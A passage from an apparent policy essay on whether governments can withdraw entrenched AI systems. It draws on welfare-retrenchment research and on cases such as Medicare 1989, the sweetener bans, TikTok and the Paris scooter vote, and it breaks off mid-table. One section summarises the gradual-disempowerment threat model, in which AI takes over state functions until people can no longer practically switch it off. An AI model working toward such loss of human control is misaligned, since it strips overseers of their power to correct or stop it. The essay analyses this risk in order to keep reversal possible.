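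The most alarming claim by Park and colleagues is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The equation doesn't support this. They reason that people with no skill relearn at a rate of *α* times *ε*, or a hundredth of *α*, but that is only the starting rate, and relearning speeds up as people regain skill. If a ban brings *D* to zero, skill rises from nothing to half its full level in about 4.6/*α*. If *α* is 0.5 a year, an office at 50% of full skill would reach about 62% a year later, and recovery from nothing to half would take about nine years. Their sensitivity test is consistent with this, since cutting *ε* to a twenty-fifth of its size made recovery take 2.8 times as long, not 25 times.

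Nine years is still too long for a benefits office to wait. But at the same *α*, an office that had kept 30% of its skill would recover to half in about twenty months. In the simulations, people keep about 30% of their skill if they do a fifth of their work without AI, compared with 16% if they don't. A real office could also bring back retired staff. So the main danger is losing almost all of the skill, and a manager can check for that by asking staff to process some claims by hand.

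### Keeping the formal power to stop AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in this way without deciding to. As Jedlička summarises the argument before criticising it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI replaces people first in jobs and then in economic decisions, while AI-made content changes the culture. AI also takes over running the state, which becomes effective but gives citizens little part in governing it. Parliament could still vote to switch the systems off, but officials would rely on those systems to carry out the vote. A state that no longer needed most people's labour would also have less reason to listen to the public.

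If this view is right, successful withdrawals of single products are weaker evidence than they seem that a government could stop using AI. A ministry can drop one company's model because another company's model can do the work, as in the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, so the work doesn't go back to people. A government could make many such replacements without learning whether it could manage without AI.

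Jedlička objects that in this scenario every feedback makes matters worse and nobody seriously resists. People have often organised against technologies that threatened them, and he expects them to do so again, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. That seems right for the near future, while employers still need workers who can strike. It is less reassuring later, because in this scenario employers stop needing them. The disagreement is about whether people will resist while resistance can still have some effect.

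Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a more practical test for permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people while they can still overrule or replace it and still have institutions able to change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way to restore human control is left. If a benefits office no longer knows how to calculate payments, its government can still hire and train staff or buy another system.

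### Models that anyone can download

A supplier can turn off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall other people's copies of an open-weight model.

Even if a model was never released, it is hard to be certain that every copy has been deleted. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies in many places, because developers train a model on many machines at once and save versions along the way. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove to a sceptical outsider that no copies remain. A few specialised chips are enough to run a frontier model, although training one may take 10,000 to 100,000. Barnett therefore rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

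That rating is for models so dangerous that one surviving copy is a serious problem. Most reversals don't require deleting every copy. If a government wants hospitals to stop using a faulty diagnostic model, it can inspect the hospitals, and a forgotten copy on a student's laptop does no harm. The government is in a far worse position if people use the model for fraud, because fraudsters are very unlikely to delete it.

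American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models gives some idea of how long an ordinary withdrawal would take. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this use and warned that if the models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They had in mind the network equipment made by two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

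The chairs argue that AI will be harder to remove than radios on a tower because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. But the foreword to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says only that replacing such adapted models "can take months of work". What the companies told investigators also suggests that replacement would take months. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system and could end most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's customised Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, which is heavy use but doesn't show how long replacing them would take.

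Even at six months per company, the country could take years if officials don't know which companies to approach. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so there were no sales records to search. The chairs want suppliers to list the models inside each product, which should shorten the search considerably.

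A list wouldn't make switching easier. The chairs concede that American developers offer no downloadable model with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. Until they do, a company that obeyed a ban would probably face higher bills or a worse product. A company that ignored the ban could keep its copy running, and the Chinese developer couldn't turn it off either.

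## The view that entrenched arrangements can be undone

European support for biofuels, fuels made from crops, began with a broad coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. Some of the coalition turned against the policy after people learned more about how much land the crops took up and how they affected food prices. The European Union then reduced its support but didn't end it. The political scientist Grace Skogstad, who traced this history in 2017, found that the policy had mostly strengthened its own support in the early years and weakened it later.

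In *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver used the term self-undermining feedback for any policy feedback that weakens support for an arrangement over time. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for feedback that strengthens support, so they tended to find arrangements that got harder to remove with age. If AI deployments can also lose support this way, a government that can't withdraw a system this year may be able to in three years, even if it is no braver or more skilful.

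### How an arrangement loses its supporters

Entrenched arrangements can be undone when organised groups start to suffer losses they hadn't expected, as may happen when a group accepts an arrangement for its quick gains. In a study of American states' clean-energy laws, Leah Stokes found that electricity and fossil-fuel companies fought the laws harder once they realised how much the laws could cost them. She calls the early uncertainty about a law's effects "the fog of enactment".

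Something similar could happen with an AI supplier's business customers. Suppose a chain of travel agents builds its booking service on a supplier's model, and two years later the supplier starts selling holidays itself. The chain still depends on the model as much as before, but it now wants the government to restrict the supplier, and it has lawyers and a trade association to help make its case. An estimate of opposition to restrictions that counted every dependent customer would wrongly include this chain.

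Jacobs and Weaver's next mechanism involves politicians' and voters' dislike of losses. That dislike usually protects what people already have, but an existing arrangement can also impose losses, and a politician who wants to get rid of it has a reason to look for them. An opposition member attacking a benefits office's AI system would find families whose payments had stopped and put them on television, rather than promise a slightly lower error rate. This works only if somebody can trace the loss to the system, which is often difficult with automated decisions.

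The last mechanism is the emergence of more alternatives. Officials put up with a poor arrangement when nobody can describe a better one, and the people losing from it have the strongest reason to look for one. Jacobs and Weaver expect more alternatives to emerge where several groups have expertise than where one close-knit group has it all. New AI models appear far more often than new pension systems, so alternatives should multiply faster for AI. But a ministry may still have few alternatives if only its supplier understands how its system works, even when many models are on sale.

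None of this makes decline inevitable. The same arrangement can gain some supporters while losing others, and it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. There is better evidence against the opposite assumption, that any popular programme will generate the support that protects it. Galvin and Thurston point out in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold and others unravel later.

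### Why some reforms last

Withdrawing an AI system is also a reform, so a later government can undo it. Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms after they become law. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes Patashnik's cases as the most difficult kind, because they serve the general public without help from powerful interest groups and often against those groups' wishes. Many AI withdrawals would be reforms of this kind.

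Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms break up the old relationships around a policy and change the politics that follows. Airline deregulation is one of his cases. In 1978 Congress began to let American airlines choose their own routes and fares, and it later closed the board that had set them. The airlines rebuilt their networks around the new freedom. Anyone who wanted to restore the old system would have had to recreate the board and overcome opposition from companies that had invested heavily in operating without it. The tax reform of 1986 was less durable. It removed many tax breaks, but the congressional committees that had granted them kept the power to grant more, and lobbyists went back to those committees.

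A withdrawal is more likely to last if some people come to depend on it. A ministry might withdraw an AI system for scoring claims but keep the contract and data connections, and not fix the staff shortage that led it to buy the system. A new minister could then switch the system on again within days. If the ministry hires caseworkers instead, they and their union will object to the system's return. The drawback is that they would defend a mistaken withdrawal just as firmly as a justified one.

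A restriction that irritates people every day is especially vulnerable to repeal. In the 1970s American regulators required that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The rule annoyed drivers each time they got in, and those whose lives it saved might never know it. Congress abolished the requirement in 1974. An AI rule that interrupts every conversation with a warning could also be repealed, even if the warnings do some good.

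### Medicare in 1989 and the Affordable Care Act in 2017

Two American health laws suggest that the timing of a law's gains and losses matters more than how much good it would eventually do. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act to protect people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, against very large medical bills. The House approved it by 328 to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11, and the American Association of Retired Persons supported it.

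Congress made the beneficiaries pay for the new benefits. Everyone owed a small flat premium, and roughly the better-off 40% also owed a surtax of up to $800 per person in 1989. Many of the people who would pay most already had similar cover through a former employer or a private policy, so they would immediately lose money for something they already had. The hospital benefit began in 1989, but few people need a very long hospital stay in any one year. The limit on doctors' bills was due in 1990, and most of the drug benefit in 1991.

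In August 1989, angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for taxes, to protest the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act. That October the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal the act, and the repeal became law by the end of the year. Poorer pensioners stood to gain a good deal from the act, but most of them had not yet received any benefits they would miss.

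The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law of 2010, had much stronger opponents. By 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and they had been promising repeal for seven years. The House passed a repeal bill by four votes. In July the Senate rejected the last of several versions by 51 to 49.

By then millions of people had insurance through the law. Republicans could not agree on a replacement that would keep twenty million or more people from losing cover, and most of those people had no similar policy to fall back on. Congress had also scheduled some of the law's popular parts to start early and an unpopular one, a charge on people without insurance, to start later. In December 2017 Congress cut that charge to zero, removing the part that people experienced as a loss and leaving most of the rest alone.

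The people facing an immediate loss wanted repeal in 1989 but opposed it in 2017. Party support for the two laws also differed. Both parties had voted for the 1988 law, so neither had much reason to defend it, whereas every Democratic senator voted against repeal in 2017. Jacobs and Mettler argue in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that party loyalty can also offset the effect of benefits on opinion, which may help explain why the later law was still in danger after seven years. The beneficiaries made repeal very difficult but not impossible, since the vice president could have broken a tie in favour of the final bill if one more senator had supported it.

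Most consumer AI products bring benefits first and any harm later, the same order that protected the 2010 law. An AI system inside a public agency may be more like the 1988 law, because staff have to retrain and correct its errors in the first year, while the minister expects savings a few years later. If harm comes to light during that first year, many of the system's users may welcome its removal.

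### What voters did when governments cut benefits

Pierson's argument depends on the claim that voters punish a government for cuts more than they reward it for improvements. In *Risky business?*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) tested this claim using British laws from 1946 to 2014 and Danish laws from 1957 to 2014. They recorded changes to thirteen features of pensions and unemployment protection, including how much people received, for how long and from what age, and classed each change as a cutback or an expansion.

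They then compared the number of changes in each year with the governing parties' average support in opinion polls the following year. Their estimates allow for economic growth, inflation, unemployment, the government's time in office and, in Denmark, the number of parties in the cabinet. The figures below are percentage points of support gained or lost for each change in the law.

| Programme | One cutback | One expansion |
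|---|---|---|
| British pensions | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| British unemployment protection | −0.6 | +2.3 |
| Danish pensions | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Danish unemployment protection | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Voters punished cuts, except those to Danish unemployment protection, where the estimated effect is too close to zero to mean much. Danish governments lost support for making that programme more generous, which Lee and colleagues call a puzzle. British pensions were the only programme where cuts lost governments more support than expansions gained them, and even that gap could be due to chance. A British government that made one cut and one improvement to pensions in the same year lost about half a point of support, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

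In the earlier example, a ban on a product that made fraud easier only broke even, because voters counted losses double. If voters weighed losses and gains equally, the ban would come out well ahead, provided that they noticed the frauds it prevented as readily as a pensioner notices a bigger pension.

The finding of equal weights is also less secure than it looks. The count treats a slightly longer waiting period and a deep cut in payments as one change each. The estimates with full controls rest on 53 years in Britain and 49 in Denmark. Lee and colleagues calculated their margins of error by grouping years by type of government, which gives only two groups in Britain and three in Denmark. The method needs many more groups to be reliable. With so little data, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. For British pensions, the central estimate is still that a cut reduces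 support for the government by 70% more than an expansion increases it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that governments may hide their cuts and advertise their improvements, so that voters miss many cuts but react strongly to the ones they notice. If so, part of Pierson's claim would still hold. Governments probably also avoid the cuts that would anger people most, so those never enter the data. A ban on a popular app is hard to hide, so the figures may understate how much voters would punish one. Still, in these figures a government usually loses around a point or less after a cut, which could decide a close election but is far from ruinous.

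### Did Pierson undercount the cuts?

Another criticism is that governments cut more of the welfare state than Pierson thought. Clayton and Pontusson (1998), in *Welfare-State Retrenchment Revisited*, followed events into the 1990s and found his case for the welfare state's resilience less convincing. Sweden's unemployment benefit, already down to 80% of earnings in Pierson's account, fell to 75%. They argue that such a cut would have been minor at 1980s unemployment rates but became more serious once far more people were out of work.

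Clayton and Pontusson also objected to measuring the welfare state by its share of GDP, because the need for it was growing. Between 1979 and 1995, the gap between well-paid and badly paid men widened by more than a third in Britain and the United States. A government that spends the same share while more people need help is doing less for each of them. Pierson had looked mainly at cash benefits, but they found that the most significant cutbacks in Britain and Sweden were in public services. Pierson later conceded that he had underestimated retrenchment in Britain, as Hacker (2004) notes in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*.

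Pierson's defenders reply that his critics mostly attack a simplified version of his argument. Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer (2019), in *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*, trace the idea of an immovable welfare state to two articles he wrote after the book. The book itself reports deep cuts to British pensions, and to housing and unemployment insurance in both Britain and the United States, and explains how governments avoided political punishment for them. Jensen and Wenzelburger had also worked on the study of British and Danish voters, so they knew that the electoral evidence was mixed. All three argue that the theory still holds, because politicians mostly behaved as if cuts could lose them the next election.

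This is fair to the book, and it largely supports the third view, since it implies that a determined government can make large cuts if it finds the right method. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because a programme's survival can always be explained afterwards by the strength of its beneficiaries, and its removal by the government's skill. To predict anything about an AI system, somebody would have to measure the strength of its users before the government acted.

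A minister who wrongly expects a huge backlash will leave a harmful AI system running, just as she would if the backlash were real. But evidence can correct a mistaken fear. If governments withdrew a few harmful systems and nobody lost an election over it, that might be enough to correct this one.

### Obfuscation, division and compensation

Pierson named three methods that governments use to reduce resistance to a cut. One is obfuscation, which hides the loss or who is responsible for it, often by delay. Lee and colleagues' British data include a 1995 law that raised women's pension age from 60 to 65. The increase began only in 2010, and many of the women affected later complained that nobody had told them in time to plan.

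A government could quietly remove an AI system from its own offices. It could tighten the conditions for renewing the contract, so that it lapses a year after the next election, or reduce the number of cases that staff may send through the system until they stop using it. Few people outside the offices would notice. People whom the system had wrongly refused would not learn of the withdrawal, so they couldn't claim compensation. Other agencies might keep buying the same product and causing the same harm, because the government had not published its reason for dropping it.

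Obfuscation works much less well with a consumer product, because users quickly notice when they lose it. Division, which takes the product away from some users but not others, works better there. A government might bar a companion app for under-18s this year and for everyone else in two years, or order small firms to stop using a hiring tool while letting large ones keep it.

Each of these orders would be public, so division need not involve deceit. But a government looking for the least resistance will impose the losses on the people least able to resist, and they may not be the people most at risk. If the hiring tool discriminates, large firms probably expose far more applicants to that discrimination than small ones do.

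Governments can compensate those who lose from a reversal. An education ministry, for example, could withdraw a faulty tutoring system from schools and announce money for human tutors on the same day. The British and Danish figures suggest that this pairing can cancel the electoral damage. Compensation is also the easiest of the three methods to defend in public, because its cost appears in a budget that legislators can debate. But the money may go to whoever complains most effectively. Suppliers who expect payment whenever the government withdraws a product also have less reason to make it safe and more reason to make it hard to stop using.

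### Change without repeal

A government may not need to repeal anything to undo an entrenched arrangement. Hacker argues that Pierson and others, by concentrating on new laws, missed much of what happened to American social protection. His main example is drift, in which the rules stay the same while circumstances change and people end up with less protection. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a clause, barely noticed at the time, that freed health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans. As the number of uninsured Americans grew, the clause increasingly stopped states from responding, and employers could keep it in place just by preventing a vote to change it.

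Hacker expects drift where opponents can neither change the law nor adapt the existing policy to a new purpose. Where they can do either or both, he expects other kinds of change. The table applies his four types of change to an AI system that a public agency uses to decide claims.

| | Law hard to change | Law easier to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy hard to redirect from inside** | Drift: the agency never updates the system, which handles fewer claims as the benefit rules change | Layering: legislators add a human route beside the system and let claimants choose |
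| **Policy easy to redirect from inside** | Conversion: managers keep the system but use it only to check decisions that staff have made | Revision: legislators end or replace the system |

Drift is the worst of these for accountability. Nobody announces a decision, so voters have no one to question. Officials can truthfully say the system is still in service while the people who relied on it wait longer each month. Drift is also slow, so a harmful system keeps doing harm as it declines.

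Drift can just as easily protect an AI deployment. Suppose a legislature writes safety rules for chatbots that answer questions, and suppliers then release agents that spend their customers' money. The old rules remain in force but cover less and less of what the products do. Like the American employers, the suppliers only have to block an update to the rules. Drift probably protects AI deployments more often than it undermines them, because AI products change much faster than laws do.

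Conversion keeps people formally in charge of decisions, but busy staff may change their answers to match the system's. Layering looks better than either because claimants can see both the human and automated routes, and the agency has to keep people who know how to do the work. If most claimants choose the human route, closing the automated one later should cause little trouble. In the meantime, the agency pays for two systems, and the faulty one can still harm anyone who stays with it.

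### Agreement between rival parties

A government can also try to keep the opposition from campaigning on the loss. The obvious way is for both sides to vote for the same bill. Hering (2005), in *Welfare Restructuring without Partisan Cooperation*, describes a less visible way, which he calls collusion and compares to firms matching one another's prices without signing a cartel agreement. The parties stop offering voters the popular but expensive option and compete over the details of the unpopular one.

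His case is German pensions from 1995 to 2004. The Social Democrats came to power in 1998 and halted cuts that the Christian Democrats had passed the year before. In 1999 they made their own cuts, which saved about the same amount. The leaders of both parties then met privately, and a joint working group negotiated for months. When a government plan would have let pensions fall to 54% of wages, the Christian Democrats asked for a floor of about 64%. The government added one, but the Christian Democrats still voted against the final law in 2001.

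The arrangement nearly broke down over cuts to widows' pensions, which the Christian Democrats threatened to make an election issue. The government reversed some of the cuts, and its labour minister, Walter Riester, said he wanted to "keep this issue out of future election campaigns". Pensions did not become a divisive issue in the 2002 election. Hering acknowledges that much of his evidence is indirect, and that budget pressure could have pushed both parties the same way without any understanding between them. But the letters between the leaders and Riester's remark make some coordination likely, at least in the middle of the period.

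The leaders of the two largest parties might agree that neither would promise to restore an AI system after it was withdrawn. They could still attack each other over the timetable or the cost of the replacement. The agreement would remove much of the minister's risk, because angry users would have no major party to turn to. It would also take a choice away from voters without telling them, and a smaller party could win support by promising to restore the system. A similar agreement could just as easily protect a harmful system from withdrawal, especially if both parties had bought it while in office.

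## Can organised users defeat a ban? Sweeteners, TikTok and scooters

Americans lost one artificial sweetener in 1969 and kept another in 1977, although the evidence against the two was much the same. Sweeteners are a good test of the view that people who benefit from a product can usually block its withdrawal. Shops can clear diet cola off their shelves in an afternoon, so a ban that fails does so for political rather than technical reasons. Video apps and rental scooters are nearly as easy to remove. If the view is right, bans on such products should usually fail once enough people like them. Bans that succeed despite millions of users would suggest that governments can undo entrenched arrangements.

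### Two sweeteners, eight years apart

Cyclamate became a mass product in the 1960s, when food companies advertised diet foods and soft drinks heavily on television, according to *Advising or Legitimizing?*, a history of the cyclamate ban. Then some rats in a two-year feeding study developed bladder tumours. Their doses were equivalent to 350 bottles of diet cola a day, at least 100 times what avid users consumed, according to EBSCO's *Artificial Sweetener Cyclamate Is Introduced*. ChemistryViews' *The Saccharin Saga* reports that 8 of 60 rats developed tumours and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food additives, saw no indication that people were at risk.

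Under a provision called the Delaney clause, regulators could not treat an additive as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. On 18 October 1969 Robert Finch, the health secretary, announced that cyclamate would leave the market by 1 February 1970. He first planned to let people keep buying cyclamate products for health reasons, then tightened the order to include diet sodas. Users still had saccharin, which has a more bitter aftertaste. The rats had eaten a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, but the FDA banned only the cyclamate.

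On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin too, because Canadian studies had linked it to bladder cancer in rats. Saccharin was by then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Canada announced its own ban the same day, but cyclamate was still legal there, as American Heritage points out, so Canadian dieters could switch to it. Americans, who had no substitute, were furious. In April the agency offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder, but not in prepared food and drinks. Diabetics could still have sweetened their coffee, but there would have been no more diet soda, and the offer didn't satisfy Congress.

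The Senate voted 87 to 7 on 15 September to stop the FDA from banning saccharin, as Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 382* records. The House passed the bill by voice vote, so individual votes weren't recorded, and President Carter signed it without comment, according to a news account from the time in Reason's *Saccharin Saga*. The *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) became law on 23 November. It blocked the ban for 18 months and ordered studies of saccharin's risks and benefits.

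Nearly everyone involved found a way to avoid blame. FDA officials said the law had left them no choice. Congress could have weakened the Delaney clause or declared saccharin safe, but its members would have had to answer for any cancers that followed. They instead asked for research and a label warning that saccharin "may be hazardous to your health", which left the decision to the buyer. Congress then kept renewing the moratorium. The Senate passed the 1985 renewal by 94 to 1 (Voteview, *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 48*), and *Public Law 99-46* (1985) extended the moratorium to May 1987.

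The ban had a serious scientific defence, though the large doses given to rats made it easy to mock. Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* argued that the risk might be proportional to the dose. If so, and if an enormous dose gives cancer to one animal in ten, a thousandth of that dose would give it to one in 10,000, or 5,000 of 50 million regular users. No affordable study could detect a risk that small directly, so researchers give large doses to a few rats.

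The calculation depends on people reacting to saccharin as rats do. The FDA dropped its proposal in 1991 because of new studies, Congress repealed the warnings in 1996 and 2000, and the Environmental Protection Agency eventually agreed that saccharin was not hazardous. So the users who defeated the ban turned out to be right, though perhaps by luck, since few of them can have known much about the science. A blocked reversal is evidence that a government lacked the power to act, but not that people were harmed as a result.

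Later studies also failed to show a strong link between cyclamate and cancer, according to another EBSCO article, yet the American ban remains. Aspartame and other sweeteners arrived in the 1980s and removed the need for cyclamate. A good substitute makes a justified ban easier, but it also means few people will campaign to correct a mistaken one.

The same agency applied the same clause to similar evidence in 1969 and 1977. The most obvious difference is that in 1969 dieters could still buy another sweetener. But much else changed between those years, and people who had already lost one sweetener may have been less patient about losing a second.

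### TikTok in the United States

TikTok is a short-video app whose Chinese parent company, ByteDance, develops its recommendation algorithm in China. American officials feared that ByteDance would have to give users' data to the Chinese government or adjust the feed to suit it. President Trump tried to ban the app by executive order in August 2020, but federal courts blocked the ban before it took effect because he had exceeded his emergency powers. The Biden administration then negotiated with the company over safeguards but judged its offer inadequate. Congress passed a law instead, which President Biden signed in April 2024 (Lennett and Hendrix, 2025).

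TikTok had over 170 million American users, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The law made it illegal for other companies, such as app stores, to distribute, maintain or update the app unless ByteDance gave up control, but it did not forbid users to watch it. Savage reports that fines could reach $5,000 per user, so a company that served all 170 million could in theory owe $850 billion.

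The ban was to start on 19 January 2025, 270 days after the law passed. That was after the presidential election and one day before the winner took office. Members of Congress could also say that they had asked for a sale, not a ban. In court, though, the government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible.

Groups of users and creators sued alongside the company and lost. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January, while accepting that a ban would burden users' speech "in a non-trivial way". TikTok was offline for some hours and came back on 19 January. Trump, who had promised to save the app, took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, apparently because they feared the fines (Engadget, *Here are the letters*, 2025).

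The law let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* lists four orders delaying enforcement, in January, April, June and September 2025, the last of which ran until 16 December. In April Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to the companies that carry TikTok, in letters collected in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). She assured them that they had broken no law, and told Apple and Google that the government was irrevocably giving up any claims against them for the period. Rozenshtein (2025) objected in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that on this theory a president could nullify Congress's foreign-affairs powers whenever he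 found them inconvenient.

Public support for a ban had fallen a long way before any of this. These are the results of Pew's surveys of US adults, the middle two as the South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s possible US ban losing support among Americans, Pew survey finds* gives them:

| Survey | Support a ban |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% |
| Early 2025 | 34% |

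These figures fit Pierson's warning that early polls understate the opposition to a cut. But support also fell among people who didn't use TikTok, and the share of adults who saw the app as a national security threat fell from 59% in 2023 to 49%, according to the Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025). In that survey, 12% of users and 45% of non-users wanted a ban. Overall, 34% supported it, 32% opposed it and the rest were unsure, so Trump was not giving way to majority opposition.

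By then, TikTok's users had lost in Congress and in the Supreme Court. They kept the app because Trump gained politically by rescuing it. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by 2025 he regularly boasted of his popularity on it, according to a Reuters report that Hiru News carried. Blame avoidance explains Congress's conduct fairly well, since legislators had left the sale to ByteDance and enforcement to whoever was president. Biden had signed the law, but he left office the day after it took effect. Trump's conduct looks more like credit-claiming. In his order approving the sale, he said it would help "the millions of Americans who enjoy TikTok every day".

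It is hard to tell how much the users contributed. ByteDance's investors had a lot of money at stake, and by the company's count, 7.5 million American businesses were on the app. In her letters, Bondi justified the delay by citing the president's responsibility for national security and foreign policy, which may have been a pretext but may also have been partly true.

### What the sale changed

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the ban was supposed to start. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) puts TikTok's American users at 200 million by then, so the number of people who depended on the app had apparently grown from 170 million while the president was not enforcing the law. Both figures are generous, since only about a third of Americans told pollsters they had used the app.

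Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each hold 15% of the new American venture, and that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and is the largest single shareholder. Its wholly owned companies also keep the shopping, advertising and marketing business, TikTok's main source of revenue, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*.

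Almost nothing changed for users, which is the main political attraction of this kind of reversal. It is less certain that it removed the danger. The law forbids the American operation from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, but FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that ByteDance could still manipulate content because it controls the source code. Investors in rival companies went to court in March 2026, and their *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that the extensions were illegal and that ByteDance can still take Americans' data.

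The government's lawyers disagree. In July, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the venture is independent and is retraining the algorithm on American data, but it cites a letter from the venture's own general counsel for both points. In August, the White House budget office's *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) told agencies that their staff could use TikTok on government devices again. Senator Ed Markey had called the 2024 law rushed but still considers the security risk real. In May, he complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Members of a House committee plan to question TikTok's representatives on 15 December (Kommersant, 2026).

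The government achieved a kind of reversal by replacing the app's owner. But if the critics are right, it spared users a loss by leaving much of the original problem in place. An AI company could offer a similar deal, with a new board and local data storage but an otherwise unchanged model, and legislators would find it very tempting.

### India's ban on the same app

India banned TikTok on 29 June 2020, a few weeks before Trump's first attempt. The information technology ministry used an existing power to block 59 apps at once, and PIB's *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps* (2020) listed TikTok first. The release gave no count of users, but India was one of the app's largest markets. The government described the ban as an emergency measure against apps that secretly sent users' data abroad.

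DW's *India bans TikTok and other Chinese apps* (2020) reported that India's ban followed a deadly border clash with China. Anyone who campaigned to save TikTok would have been defending a Chinese company just after Indian and Chinese troops had fought. The government also said that representatives of more than one party had raised concerns about the apps, so angry users had no obvious ally in parliament. American politicians also spoke of a threat from China, but to most Americans it was an unseen risk to their data.

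Indian users also had no time to organise. The government published its decision at 8.47 pm, without a vote or months of hearings. Linklaters, a law firm, described it as an interim order, and The Business Standard's *India to impose permanent ban on 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok* later reported that the ministry was making the ban permanent. By then users had already lived without TikTok for a while, and those who had found another app had less to fight for. Many American users had known for years that they might lose TikTok.

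Access to substitutes doesn't explain why the outcomes differed between the two countries. YouTube and Instagram were available in both, but India blocked several of TikTok's Chinese rivals on the same evening as TikTok, so its users had, if anything, fewer alternatives than Americans would have had. Creators in both countries were unable to take their TikTok audiences with them to another app.

### Why Paris scooter riders stayed at home

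Paris asked its residents directly. On 2 April 2023 they could vote for or against rental electric scooters, which had arrived in the city in 2018. Charpenel (2023), in *Proclamation des résultats*, gave the official count:

| | People | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,382,322 | 100% |
| Voted | 103,084 | 7.46% |
| Against rental scooters | 91,385 | 6.61% |
| For rental scooters | 11,256 | 0.81% |

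In the Paris vote on rental e-scooters, 89% of valid votes were against keeping them. The city had about 15,000 rental scooters, according to Michigan Public's *Parisians overwhelmingly vote to expel e-scooters from their streets* (2023), which is more than the number of people who voted to keep them. The city let the three operators' contracts expire at the end of August, and DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023) reported that the ban took effect on 1 September.

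Another 80,130 votes in favour, less than 6% of the electoral roll, would have saved the scooters. Critics blamed the low turnout on how the vote was run. The legislator Sylvain Maillard complained that there was no organised campaign, no online or proxy voting and too few polling stations, Travel Tomorrow reports. But the scooters' opponents had to use the same 203 polling stations, and they outnumbered supporters at the polls by eight to one.

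Some riders, including tourists, suburban commuters and teenagers, couldn't vote because they weren't on the Paris electoral roll. The rest probably had too little to lose, since they could take the Metro, ride a bicycle or buy their own scooter, which the city still allowed. Maillard answered that many young people couldn't afford to buy one. That was a fair complaint, but it apparently didn't lead many of them to vote.

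Users don't always have more at stake than the rest of the public, so Olson's reasoning that a small group with a lot at stake will beat a large public with little doesn't necessarily favour scooter riders. Someone who steps around badly parked scooters every morning may care more about them than someone who rents one twice a month. The operators did have a concentrated interest, and *The city that pioneered electric scooters will take them off the street* (Walt, 2023) reported that they objected loudly to the result. But they couldn't vote, and too few of their customers did.

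The vote also protected the mayor, Anne Hidalgo, who had campaigned for a ban. It was only advisory, so the decision was still the city's, but she could now present the ban as Parisians' choice. The transport minister called the vote a "massive democratic flop", but criticism over low turnout is much easier to answer than the charge of taking scooters away from people on her own authority.

Not every such ban has lasted. Copenhagen banned rental scooters in October 2020 and later readmitted them, but required helmets and banned parking them in the city centre, according to New Mobility News' *Parisians vote against use of shared e-scooters* (2023).

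### When users can save a product

India's TikTok ban shows that a government can remove a product even if it has many users. It is more useful to ask what conditions allow users to save a product.

| Product | Closest alternatives | Who could have stopped the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclamate, 1969 | Saccharin | Congress, which let it stand | Withdrawn |
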